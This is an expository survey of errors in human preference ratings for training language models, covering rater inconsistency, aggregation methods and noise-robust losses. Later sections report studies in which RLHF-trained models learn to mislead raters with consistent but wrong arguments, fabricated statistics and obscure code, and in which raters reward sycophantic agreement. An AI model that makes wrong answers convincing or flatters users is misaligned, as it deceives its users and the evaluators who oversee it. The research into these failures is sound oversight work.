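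The claim that raters have no preference is the hardest to establish. It is plausible for greetings, and the survey research behind it is strong, but the 44 cases don't rule out carelessness or a badly placed slider. A better test would repeat items after several days and give a random half of the raters a "no opinion" button. If missing opinions cause the swings, raters who do well on known-answer questions should use the button on the items where ratings swing, and their remaining answers should be steadier.

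Raters with no opinion may also do less harm when they compare replies than when they score them, because random choices between two interchangeable greetings average out to a tie, which is the right answer. They do harm when they fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer reply.

### Why raters disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement between people, rather than the self-contradiction that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. It uses the individual ratings from two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs of replies, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies in each of 12,000 pairs. Raters favored different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone saw at most a slight difference.

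The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, several of which can apply to the same pair. Three of the researchers then labeled the causes in 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
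| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or invented facts in a reply | 14% | 24% |

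For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so the developer can't resolve the raters' disagreement by looking for a careless rater.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences and not from rater error. Their evidence shows that the replies usually differed in ways people could disagree about, but not that those differences caused the disagreements. Their list of causes also leaves out guessing, so if one rater clicks at random and the replies differ in length, a researcher who sees only the text may well attribute the dispute to length. Four raters with identical preferences who each picked the reply they liked less by mistake 12% of the time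 would split on about 40% of pairs, so error alone could in principle explain even the 39% disagreement in MultiPref. The causes in the table are better read as plausible reasons for a dispute.

Whatever the causes of the disputes, ordinary reward models failed to separate strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones. They scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure of this ability, where 0.5 is chance. A policy trained on such rewards can learn one side of a disputed question as confidently as it learns something everyone agrees on.

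### Whose views filtering removes

Developers often discard disputed items or the raters who disagree with their colleagues. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out the items with the most disagreement. Such filtering can remove a minority view even when the people who hold it are careful.

Suppose raters agree with a typical colleague on 80% of ordinary items, but a quarter of all items raise a question that splits them 80 to 20. A rater in the majority will agree with colleagues on about 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 80% = 80% of all items, and a rater in the minority on about 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. Removing raters whose agreement falls below 70% would then remove everyone in the minority and nobody in the majority.

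Kirk and colleagues measured a related effect by repeatedly drawing 100 people from PRISM's US sample, finding the model those people rated highest, and calculating how satisfied everyone else would be with it. When only white people were drawn, average satisfaction across the whole population appeared to be higher than with a representative draw, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have counted this as an improvement. In the same sample, the most popular model was people's top choice in only 45% of the opening turns where it appeared.

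Checking raters' demographics may not reveal which views a filter has removed. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these and other traits, including psychological ones, explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted who had a high inconsistency ratio. Their filter could therefore remove many of the more permissive raters while leaving the mix of ages, incomes and politics almost unchanged. Comparing average scores before and after filtering would reveal this shift in views.

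### What to do with a disputed item

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects physical discipline and the other lists some methods. Suppose a developer shows the pair to 40 people, half of them pet owners, and 22 prefer the reply that rejects physical discipline.

1. Repeat the item a week later, with the replies on opposite sides. If everyone were tossing a coin, about 20 of the 40 would make the same choice again, and rarely more than 26. Suppose 34 do. Most of these people have a stable preference, or at least a stable habit.
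2. Reword the question for a fresh group, keeping its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a substitute for "Is this response helpful?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would add a new criterion. With 100 people per version, only a shift of about 14 points or more would stand out from chance. Switching from comparisons to scores is less useful here. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined both formats on their most disputed items and still found no clear answer.
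3. Ask each rater for a one-sentence reason. Some may have missed a dangerous method in the list, and others may think that "harmful" refers only to harm to people. Reasons can be invented afterwards, so a pattern across many raters counts for more than one person's explanation.
4. Compare groups. If 15 of the 20 pet owners prefer the reply that rejects physical discipline but only 7 of the others do, the gap is probably too large to be chance. The reasons should show whether the groups hold different values or understand the question differently.

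| What the developer finds | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People switch, and also miss known-answer questions | Carelessness | Drop their ratings and have others redo the item |
| People switch, but do well on known-answer questions | No opinion, or a very close call | Drop the item or record a tie |
| The choice changes with the wording | Preference constructed on the spot | Fix the question and ask again |
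| Reasons reveal a missed fact or a misread criterion | Error or unclear instructions | Correct the instructions and ask again |
| Answers hold, raters understand the question alike, and they still differ | Genuine disagreement | Keep both views |

No developer can do this for every item, because at MultiPref's rate 10,000 pairs would contain 3,900 disputes. A more practical approach is to test a few dozen disputes from each type of prompt and apply the findings to the rest. If the pet owners and the others turn out to hold different values, the developer may still write into the instructions that its model should always reject physical discipline, but it should keep the ratings on record as 22 to 18.

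## Combining ratings and training on imperfect ones

Few projects can afford forty ratings of one disputed pair. A developer who can pay for 30,000 ratings usually has to choose between having 30,000 comparisons rated once each and having 10,000 rated three times each.

### One rating per comparison or three

By the formula for random flips, a comparison with flip rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² as much as a perfect one. If three raters are each right 72% of the time and err independently, their majority is right on

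0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%

of comparisons. This raises the value of a comparison from 0.19 to 0.38. But the same three ratings, spread over three comparisons, would be worth 3 × 0.19 = 0.58. If new comparisons are free, single ratings win at every level of accuracy.

But new comparisons can be expensive, since someone may have to write the prompt and check that it makes sense. The last column below gives the cost of a new comparison, measured in ratings, above which collecting three ratings per comparison is better value.

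| Accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of the majority | Value of three single ratings | Value of one majority label | Break-even cost of a new comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 ratings |
| 72% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 1.1 ratings |
| 90% | 97% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 ratings |

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. When examples are cheap and labels are expensive, it is better to label many examples once each, if the workers are good enough. Chat data usually fits that description, because users supply the prompts and a model writes the responses for almost nothing. OpenAI's 2020 summarization team mostly collected one rating per comparison. When examples are expensive, such as questions that each take a chemist an hour to write, it makes sense to have several people rate the answers.

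Some questions must go to more than one rater so that agreement between raters can be measured. In the 2020 project, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

A developer can also get the majority label of three people with fewer ratings by asking the third only when the first two disagree. At 72% accuracy, the first two disagree on 40% of comparisons, so this method produces the same labels with an average of 2.4 ratings per comparison instead of 3.

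### Why three votes gained only five points

The 2020 team measured how much a majority vote helped, using the comparisons that enough people had rated. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time, still below 81%.

The most likely reason is that the researchers made mistakes too, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If raters and researchers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 72% agreement means each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only 78% of the time, which is almost exactly what the team found. Even a label that was always right would match a researcher only 83% of the time.

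Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose raters are right 94% of the time on half of the comparisons and can only guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 72%, but a majority vote of three raters raises it only to 74%, because voting doesn't improve accuracy on the comparisons where they are guessing.

Shared errors also limit the gain. If all raters make the same mistake on a fifth of the comparisons and each is right 90% of the time on the rest, the majority is right 78% of the time. But such raters would agree with each other 86% of the time, and the 2020 raters agreed only 72% of the time, so shared errors probably weren't the main cause in that project.

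### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater. If three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right (32.4%), when the best rater and only one other are right (43.2%), or when only the two weaker raters are right (3.6%). That adds up to 79%, compared with 90% for the best rater alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker raters.

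The best rule for independent raters is to weight each vote by

log(a / (1 − a))

where a is the rater's accuracy. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best rater always wins, and the combined label is right 90% of the time. It would take six of the weaker raters, all voting the same way, to outvote the best one. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero.

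The weights can also be used to calculate how confident to be in an answer. The odds in favor of the best rater's answer are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, when the other two raters disagree with it, and about 20 to 1 when they agree.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Weighting requires the accuracies, and most comparisons have no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the accuracies and the right answers together. Suppose raters X, Y and Z, whose true accuracies are again 90%, 60% and 60%, judge the same 100 comparisons. On average, all three agree on 34. X disagrees with both of the others on 18, Y on 24 and Z on 24. The developer knows only these counts. In a simple version of the method, one round goes like this:

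1. Take the majority answer as a provisional label. X matches it on 82 comparisons, and Y and Z match it on 76 each.
2. Treat those figures as accuracies and calculate how likely each majority is to be right. Where Y and Z outvoted X, the odds are (0.76/0.24)² / (0.82/0.18), or 2.2 to 1, which is 69%. Where X was in a majority of two, the figure is 82%, and where all three agreed it is 98%.
3. Score the raters again using these probabilities. On the 18 comparisons where X stood alone, X now gets credit for 31% of them, or 5.6 right answers, instead of none. The new estimates are 78% for X and 70% for Y and Z.

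The gap between X and the others has grown from 6 points to almost 9. In the sixth round, X's rating starts to outweigh Y's and Z's combined, and after many more rounds the estimates settle at 90% for X and 60% each for Y and Z. This works because Y and Z agree with each other on only 52 comparisons, while each agrees with X on 58.

The full method replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of the probabilities that they answer A, B or "tie" when the correct answer is A, B or a tie. It can therefore allow for a rater who calls too many close comparisons ties. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied it to MultiPref, where 227 people rated 10,461 comparisons. They also gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with DPO had a length-adjusted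 win rate of 38.3% against a version of GPT-4, compared with 35.6% when all votes counted equally. With a different starting model, the win rate rose by only 1.1 points, and the score on a second test fell by 1.1 points.

Some of the gain may come from discarding disputed comparisons. The method classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties and dropped them, while equal voting dropped 12%. HelpSteer2's public release doesn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The method could hardly have learned from this which raters were careful, yet the gain was slightly larger (from 28.8% to 31.8%). They argue that the positions still reflect real differences in how people scored. They also found that dropping the comparisons raters felt least confident about helped less, so discarding probably doesn't explain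 the whole gain.

The estimates are unreliable for raters who have labelled few comparisons. Huang and colleagues traced the lowest scores in MultiPref mainly to such raters. Someone who is right 75% of the time will still get no more than two of five comparisons right about one time in ten, so it is safer to pull these estimates towards the average until more ratings arrive. The method also doesn't separately measure how hard each comparison is, so a rater who happens to be assigned hard ones will look careless. This is another reason to assign comparisons at random. Because the method assumes that each comparison has one right answer, it also gives low weight to people with minority views.

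### Where to spend the next rating

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) considers three items with votes of 2–0, 1–1 and 1–0, and a budget for one more label. If every possible level of support is equally likely beforehand, another vote on the tied item raises the chance of identifying the majority view from 50% to 69%. A vote on either of the other items has no expected gain, because one vote can't give it a new winner. When collecting preferences, a rule that favors close votes needs a cap on votes per item, because a pair on which people are evenly split could otherwise keep receiving ratings indefinitely.

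Liu and colleagues describe a related rule for training a reward model. The information in a comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers response A. It also grows with the difference between the responses in the features the model uses. Other things equal, a comparison at 50–50 gives almost three times as much information as one at 90–10. The choice of rater also matters, so some methods choose the comparison and the rater together.

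A developer can also save part of the budget for checking labels. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) trained a model on a first set of labels, used it to find likely errors and spent the rest of the budget on relabeling those items. On four language tasks with a fixed budget, this did as well as or better than every alternative tested, including collecting three labels per item for a third as many items. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise finds that targeted checks work better than random ones. It also argues that asking the same expert again can substitute for asking several people. This is reasonable for slips, but an expert who has misread the criterion will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

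### Removing or reversing suspect ratings

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used a committee of eight reward models to look for errors in HH-RLHF. In 7% of comparisons, all eight models scored the response the rater had rejected above the one the rater had chosen. In another 19%, only one to three models matched the rater's choice. In one of the clearest cases, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply suggested asking the dog and the other recommended a bed and toys, and the rater chose the first.

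Three people then judged 40 comparisons from each of four levels of agreement, with the option to call both responses good or both bad. When they overruled a label that all eight models had also rejected, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes by the original rater. When only some models disagreed, the causes were more varied. In many of the harmlessness comparisons, both responses were bad, such as two sets of instructions for cheating in an exam, but the original raters had to pick one.

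Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the labels that no model supported, removed the harmlessness comparisons with little support, and kept the rest, including those where tastes differ. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 contests against one trained on the original data. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose from 72% to 83%, but the test set had been cleaned the same way, which would make it easier to predict.

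A year later, Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The best overall was to remove every comparison for which most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with the label. Reversing the same labels was much riskier. The figures are average scores from a separate reward model:

| Dataset | Original data | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
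| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing a label helps only if it is more likely wrong than right. If 60% of the suspect labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong, and each comparison is then worth only 4% as much as one from a set with no wrong labels. Reversing also can't fix a comparison when neither ranking of the two responses is right. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect comparisons in HelpSteer2 and found many like this, with poor prompts such as bare greetings or requests to describe products without any data about them.

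They estimate that removing 20% to 30% of the labels works best, but their evidence for this is thin. On UltraFeedback, for example, filtering by the gap between the two rewards lowered the average score at every removal level from 10% to 40%. They also couldn't measure how many good labels the methods had removed. A reward model graded the results, and its preferences may well match the committee's.

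Gao and colleagues filtered their data by keeping only the pairs with a confident predicted preference. This helped when errors were concentrated on close calls or came from blurred scores. It didn't help against uniform random flips, because the flip rate among the remaining pairs was unchanged. Very strict filters hurt whatever the type of error, because they left too little data.

It is safer to use the committee to choose which comparisons people should recheck, as Yeh and colleagues also suggest. All eight models disagreed with the human rating on about 11,400 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Having people rate these again at $0.70 each would cost about $8,000.

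### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbots sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. These ratings are plentiful, and users know what they wanted, but some click without reading. The company running the chatbot can't add known-answer questions to someone's private conversation or ask them to repeat it.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with commitment rate η chooses it with probability

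½ + η(μ − ½)

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, while a user with attentiveness η = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, the first user would choose it about 37 times and the second about 27 times. An algorithm in the same family as Dawid and Skene's first estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then estimates how attentive each user probably is.

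Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users in a simulation with 400 users, using a reward model in place of an attentive person. After training on all the ratings, the policy beat its untrained version 60% of the time. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised this to 64%, and it would have reached 67% if the developer had known every user's true attentiveness. When both responses came from the same model, the filter had no useful information and the win rate stayed at 59%.

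Real users would be harder to sort. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or could have η = 0.2 and μ = 1, so the company has to estimate μ separately, for instance by having experts judge a sample. It also has to assume that μ is about the same for everyone. Someone who likes the weaker model's shorter answers, or who asks only easy questions that both models get right, will look inattentive.

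### Changing the loss

Instead of hunting for bad ratings, a developer can train on all of them with a loss that expects some to be wrong. Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as right with probability 1 − ε:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label) + ε × loss(flipped label)

Smoothing keeps the model from becoming too confident in any single rating, but it doesn't correct for flipped ratings. At ε = 0.2, flips shrink a true reward gap of 1.5 to 0.8 in the data, and smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.5.

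The unbiased loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues use for DPO, subtracts the second term instead:

unbiased loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(flipped label)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it is right on average, let L be the loss for the true choice and F the loss for its opposite. The record is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the expected value is

[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)L − εF) + ε((1 − ε)F − εL)] / (1 − 2ε)

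The terms in F cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this equals L, the loss on clean data.

The price is instability. At a reward gap of 1.5, L is 0.20 and F is 1.70, which gives these values:

| Flip rate ε | Loss if the record is right | Loss if the record is wrong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.30 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | −2.80 | 4.70 | 0.20 |
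| 0.45 | −6.55 | 8.45 | 0.20 |

Near ε = 0.5, very large positive and negative values have to cancel to leave 0.20, which takes very many comparisons, and at 0.5 the formula divides by zero. The loss also has no lower limit, so a model that memorizes individual ratings can keep lowering it by widening the reward gaps.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, published in July 2026, avoids the subtraction. Its loss adds the expected flips to the model's prediction and compares the result with the recorded choice. Up to a constant, this is

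loss = −ln[(exp(gap) + k) / (exp(gap) + 1)], with k = ε/(1 − ε)

where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. An ordinary loss responds most strongly to ratings that contradict the model, which are often the wrong ones. With the new loss, the response fades to nothing as the contradiction grows.

The researchers reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 judged how often each result beat its starting point:

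| Training loss | HH-RLHF: 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR: 0% | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| DPO with the subtracted term | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| July 2026 loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| IPO, which has no flip rate | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |

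Label smoothing hardly helped, while both real corrections still worked well even at 40%. The results were weaker for separate reward models. The subtracted term raised the average win rate by only 0.2 points with Llama, and the new loss raised it by 3.9.

These datasets already contain errors, so a correction could help even in the 0% columns, where no flips were added. But on TL;DR at 0%, IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the responses, did just as well without correcting for flips. Much of the 14-point gain over ordinary DPO there may therefore come from limiting the gaps rather than from repairing labels. At 40%, both corrections clearly beat IPO, so the correction itself must matter more.

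### What a correction needs to know

Nobody knows the true flip rate of a real dataset. The researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the best, which a developer can do only with some trusted comparisons to test against. They also prove that guessing too high a flip rate does no harm with their loss, provided that every comparison has one response that everybody would prefer if they made no errors. That condition fails when people honestly disagree. If they split 60 to 40 and no labels are wrong, correcting for 20% flips turns the split into (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67 to 33, and correcting for 40% flips turns it into (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2, or 100 to 0.

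Artificial flips are also easier to correct than real mistakes. The experimenters reversed labels at random, as the formulas assume, while real raters make most of their mistakes on particular kinds of comparison. The July 2026 loss can allow for error rates that differ between items if the developer sets ε to the highest rate for any item. But ε must stay below one half, and the error rate on an item can exceed that limit when many raters make the same mistake.

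No method in this section can correct errors that all raters share, which only evidence from outside the ratings can reveal. If Y and Z both always choose the longer response, Dawid and Skene's method rates them as accurate and X as inaccurate, because Y and Z agree perfectly. A correction for random flips can make a shared bias stronger, because it moves every recorded preference further from 50%. Suppose hurried raters choose a copied summary over an equally good paraphrase 60% of the time, and the developer corrects for 20% flips. The reward model then learns odds of 2 to 1 in favor of copying instead of 1.5 to 1. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the best policy under that reward favors copying by about 1,000 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 without the correction.

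## Mistakes that careful raters still make

The raters who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 were in a hurry, but careful raters can also share an error. Someone who reads both responses twice and follows every rule can still choose the worse one if its flaw isn't visible in the text or takes longer to check than the task allows.

### Confident errors

The raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* were clearly paying attention, but false statements had little effect on their overall scores. When one of two responses belonged to a different prompt, they rated it lower more than 97% of the time. One group marked specific errors and a separate group gave the overall scores, so that looking for errors couldn't influence the scores. The separation was necessary because when the error-checkers also gave overall scores, theirs followed the errors more closely.

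One reason is that raters didn't notice most of the false statements. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or authoritatively. Raters marked the errors, and the researchers checked up to 60 responses in each tone themselves. The figures leave out refusals:

| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
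| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters missed about nine in ten of the faulty authoritative responses, even if every one they marked really did contain an error. The researchers' figures for the default and authoritative tones differ by only about two responses, so the authoritative answers may not have been less accurate, but raters did judge them to be more accurate.

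Raters were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and the typical rater made more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error. Few people could have looked up much in that time. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but a rater today who has three minutes to check a confidently worded answer has the same problem.

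### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The researchers in that experiment chose the tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce misleading features without anyone asking for them.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more money for correct judgments. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count the raters' mistakes on 250 questions per task, before and after the model's training.

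| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | All judgments that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading; reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading; reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming; reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

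The models had barely become more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

Raters put as much effort into judging the trained model as the untrained one. They used the full three minutes with both, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The untrained model's arguments often contradicted themselves, for example by defending one answer and then ending with the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up, including statistics, was more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

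These were small models with 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated raters, who typically tried two or three simple inputs. We can therefore infer little about current systems from the rates. The most important comparison is with a model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness. That model did become more correct, and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong. The training method was the same, so the reward caused the problem.

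### Why guessing is less dangerous

A policy can win more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of its answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 55%. If training raises the share of right answers to 60%, overall approval rises to 58%. If training instead leaves accuracy unchanged but raises approval of wrong answers to 65%, overall approval rises to 67.5%. The reward model doesn't distinguish between the two gains, and a policy that has reached the limit of its knowledge can only gain approval by making its wrong answers more convincing.

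Now suppose raters guess on a fifth of the items. Both gains shrink by a fifth, from 3 points to 2.4 and from 12.5 points to 10. Guessing slows learning, but the policy can't exploit it, because the wording of an answer has no effect on a random guess. Since both gains shrink in proportion, removing the guessers doesn't make misleading any less attractive relative to being right, and a project that passes every attention check can still train a model to mislead.

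### Agreement and flattery

Raters can also prefer a response because it agrees with the user. Agreeing too much is called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response the rater had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

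Crowd workers then compared two replies to a user's misconception, one that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The misconception wasn't their own, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them, but they had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which reply was true.

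The effect of such a preference on training is less clear. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Two of these decreased when they used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses, but two of the three increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

A newer analysis suggests that raters have no general taste for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

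| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore justified, because the user was right. The 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where the users themselves vote, is the worrying figure. The figure for Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries, has the opposite sign. The cause is unclear because the datasets differ in many ways. People may be worse at judging advice about their own quarrels, although HH-RLHF's raters also chatted with the model themselves, and their figure is only 3.4.

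Even a deserved preference can teach the wrong lesson. Among HH-RLHF comparisons in which one response was more agreeable, raters chose it 59% of the time. A reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones will apply that lean to both, and with a penalty of τ = 0.1 the optimal policy would then favor agreement by about 35 to 1. Users are unlikely to complain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. (In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too flattering.)

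### Experts near the limit of their ability

Experts can catch errors that crowd workers miss, but current models increasingly produce work that experts also find hard to judge. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs checked 300 solutions by frontier models in mathematics, physics and chemistry for unsound shortcuts to the answer. They judged that between 27% and 46% of the solutions, depending on the subject, relied on such shortcuts. A rater who only compares the final answer with a key would approve a solution like this.

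The answer key may be wrong too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade models' answers on six benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts audited. The researchers could find suitable experts for only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark. Training on an incorrect key would penalize correct reasoning.

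Many judgments have no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of the other pair an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussion, the preferences they felt strongly confident about matched 68% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreadings, which discussion can fix, and others from different views on whether a technique would work.

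The final benchmark has 92 comparisons, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. It includes only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points out of five, so the 77% applies to clear cases, not to research proposals in general. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals would have produced better results, which nobody can know without carrying out the research.

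### More time and better sources

The passages in the reading task were roughly 3,700 words long. Reading one takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, but raters had three minutes. More time would almost certainly have helped, because people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers.

Giving raters 15 minutes instead of three could also have been worth the extra time. Before the model's training, raters were wrong about 41% of the time. By the formula for random flips, a judgment with that error rate is worth 0.03 of a perfect one. If 15 minutes of reading cut the error rate to 10%, each judgment would be worth 0.64, or about 19 times as much, and would take five times as long. After training, raters were wrong more than half the time, so no number of three-minute judgments would have made up for their errors.

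More time doesn't fully solve the problem, though. The first reward model in the table was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, yet the model trained with it still became more misleading. Perhaps a reward model learns what convinced those people more easily than how they checked.

Allowing raters to look things up does little good if their pay rate discourages it. Search tools helped in the Skywork project, which required raters to use them for factual questions. A developer can also ask raters for a link or quotation with every factual error they report, and then accept a documented error even if only one rater reports it. Majority voting works badly for catching factual errors. If each of four raters independently spots a false claim 30% of the time, at least one of them will spot it 76% of the time, but three or more will do so only 8% of the time.

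### AI critiques and smaller questions

An AI critic can search a response for errors and point the rater to a specific line. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested how many errors a fairly small open model, GPT-OSS-120B, could find in 140 flawed proofs. With 12 different prompts, the model correctly identified the error in all but three of the proofs. One of the most useful prompts told it to repair the proof and to call the proof wrong if the repair was more than trivial.

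A critic that objects to every proof misses no errors, so it also matters how often a critic rejects sound proofs. The researchers noticed this problem with another prompt, which brought missed errors close to zero on most models but could have done so by making them reject most proofs. Combining prompts makes false objections more likely. If each of 12 prompts wrongly objected to 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, 46% of sound proofs would receive at least one false objection. Raters who needed help to find errors may not be able to tell which objections are false.

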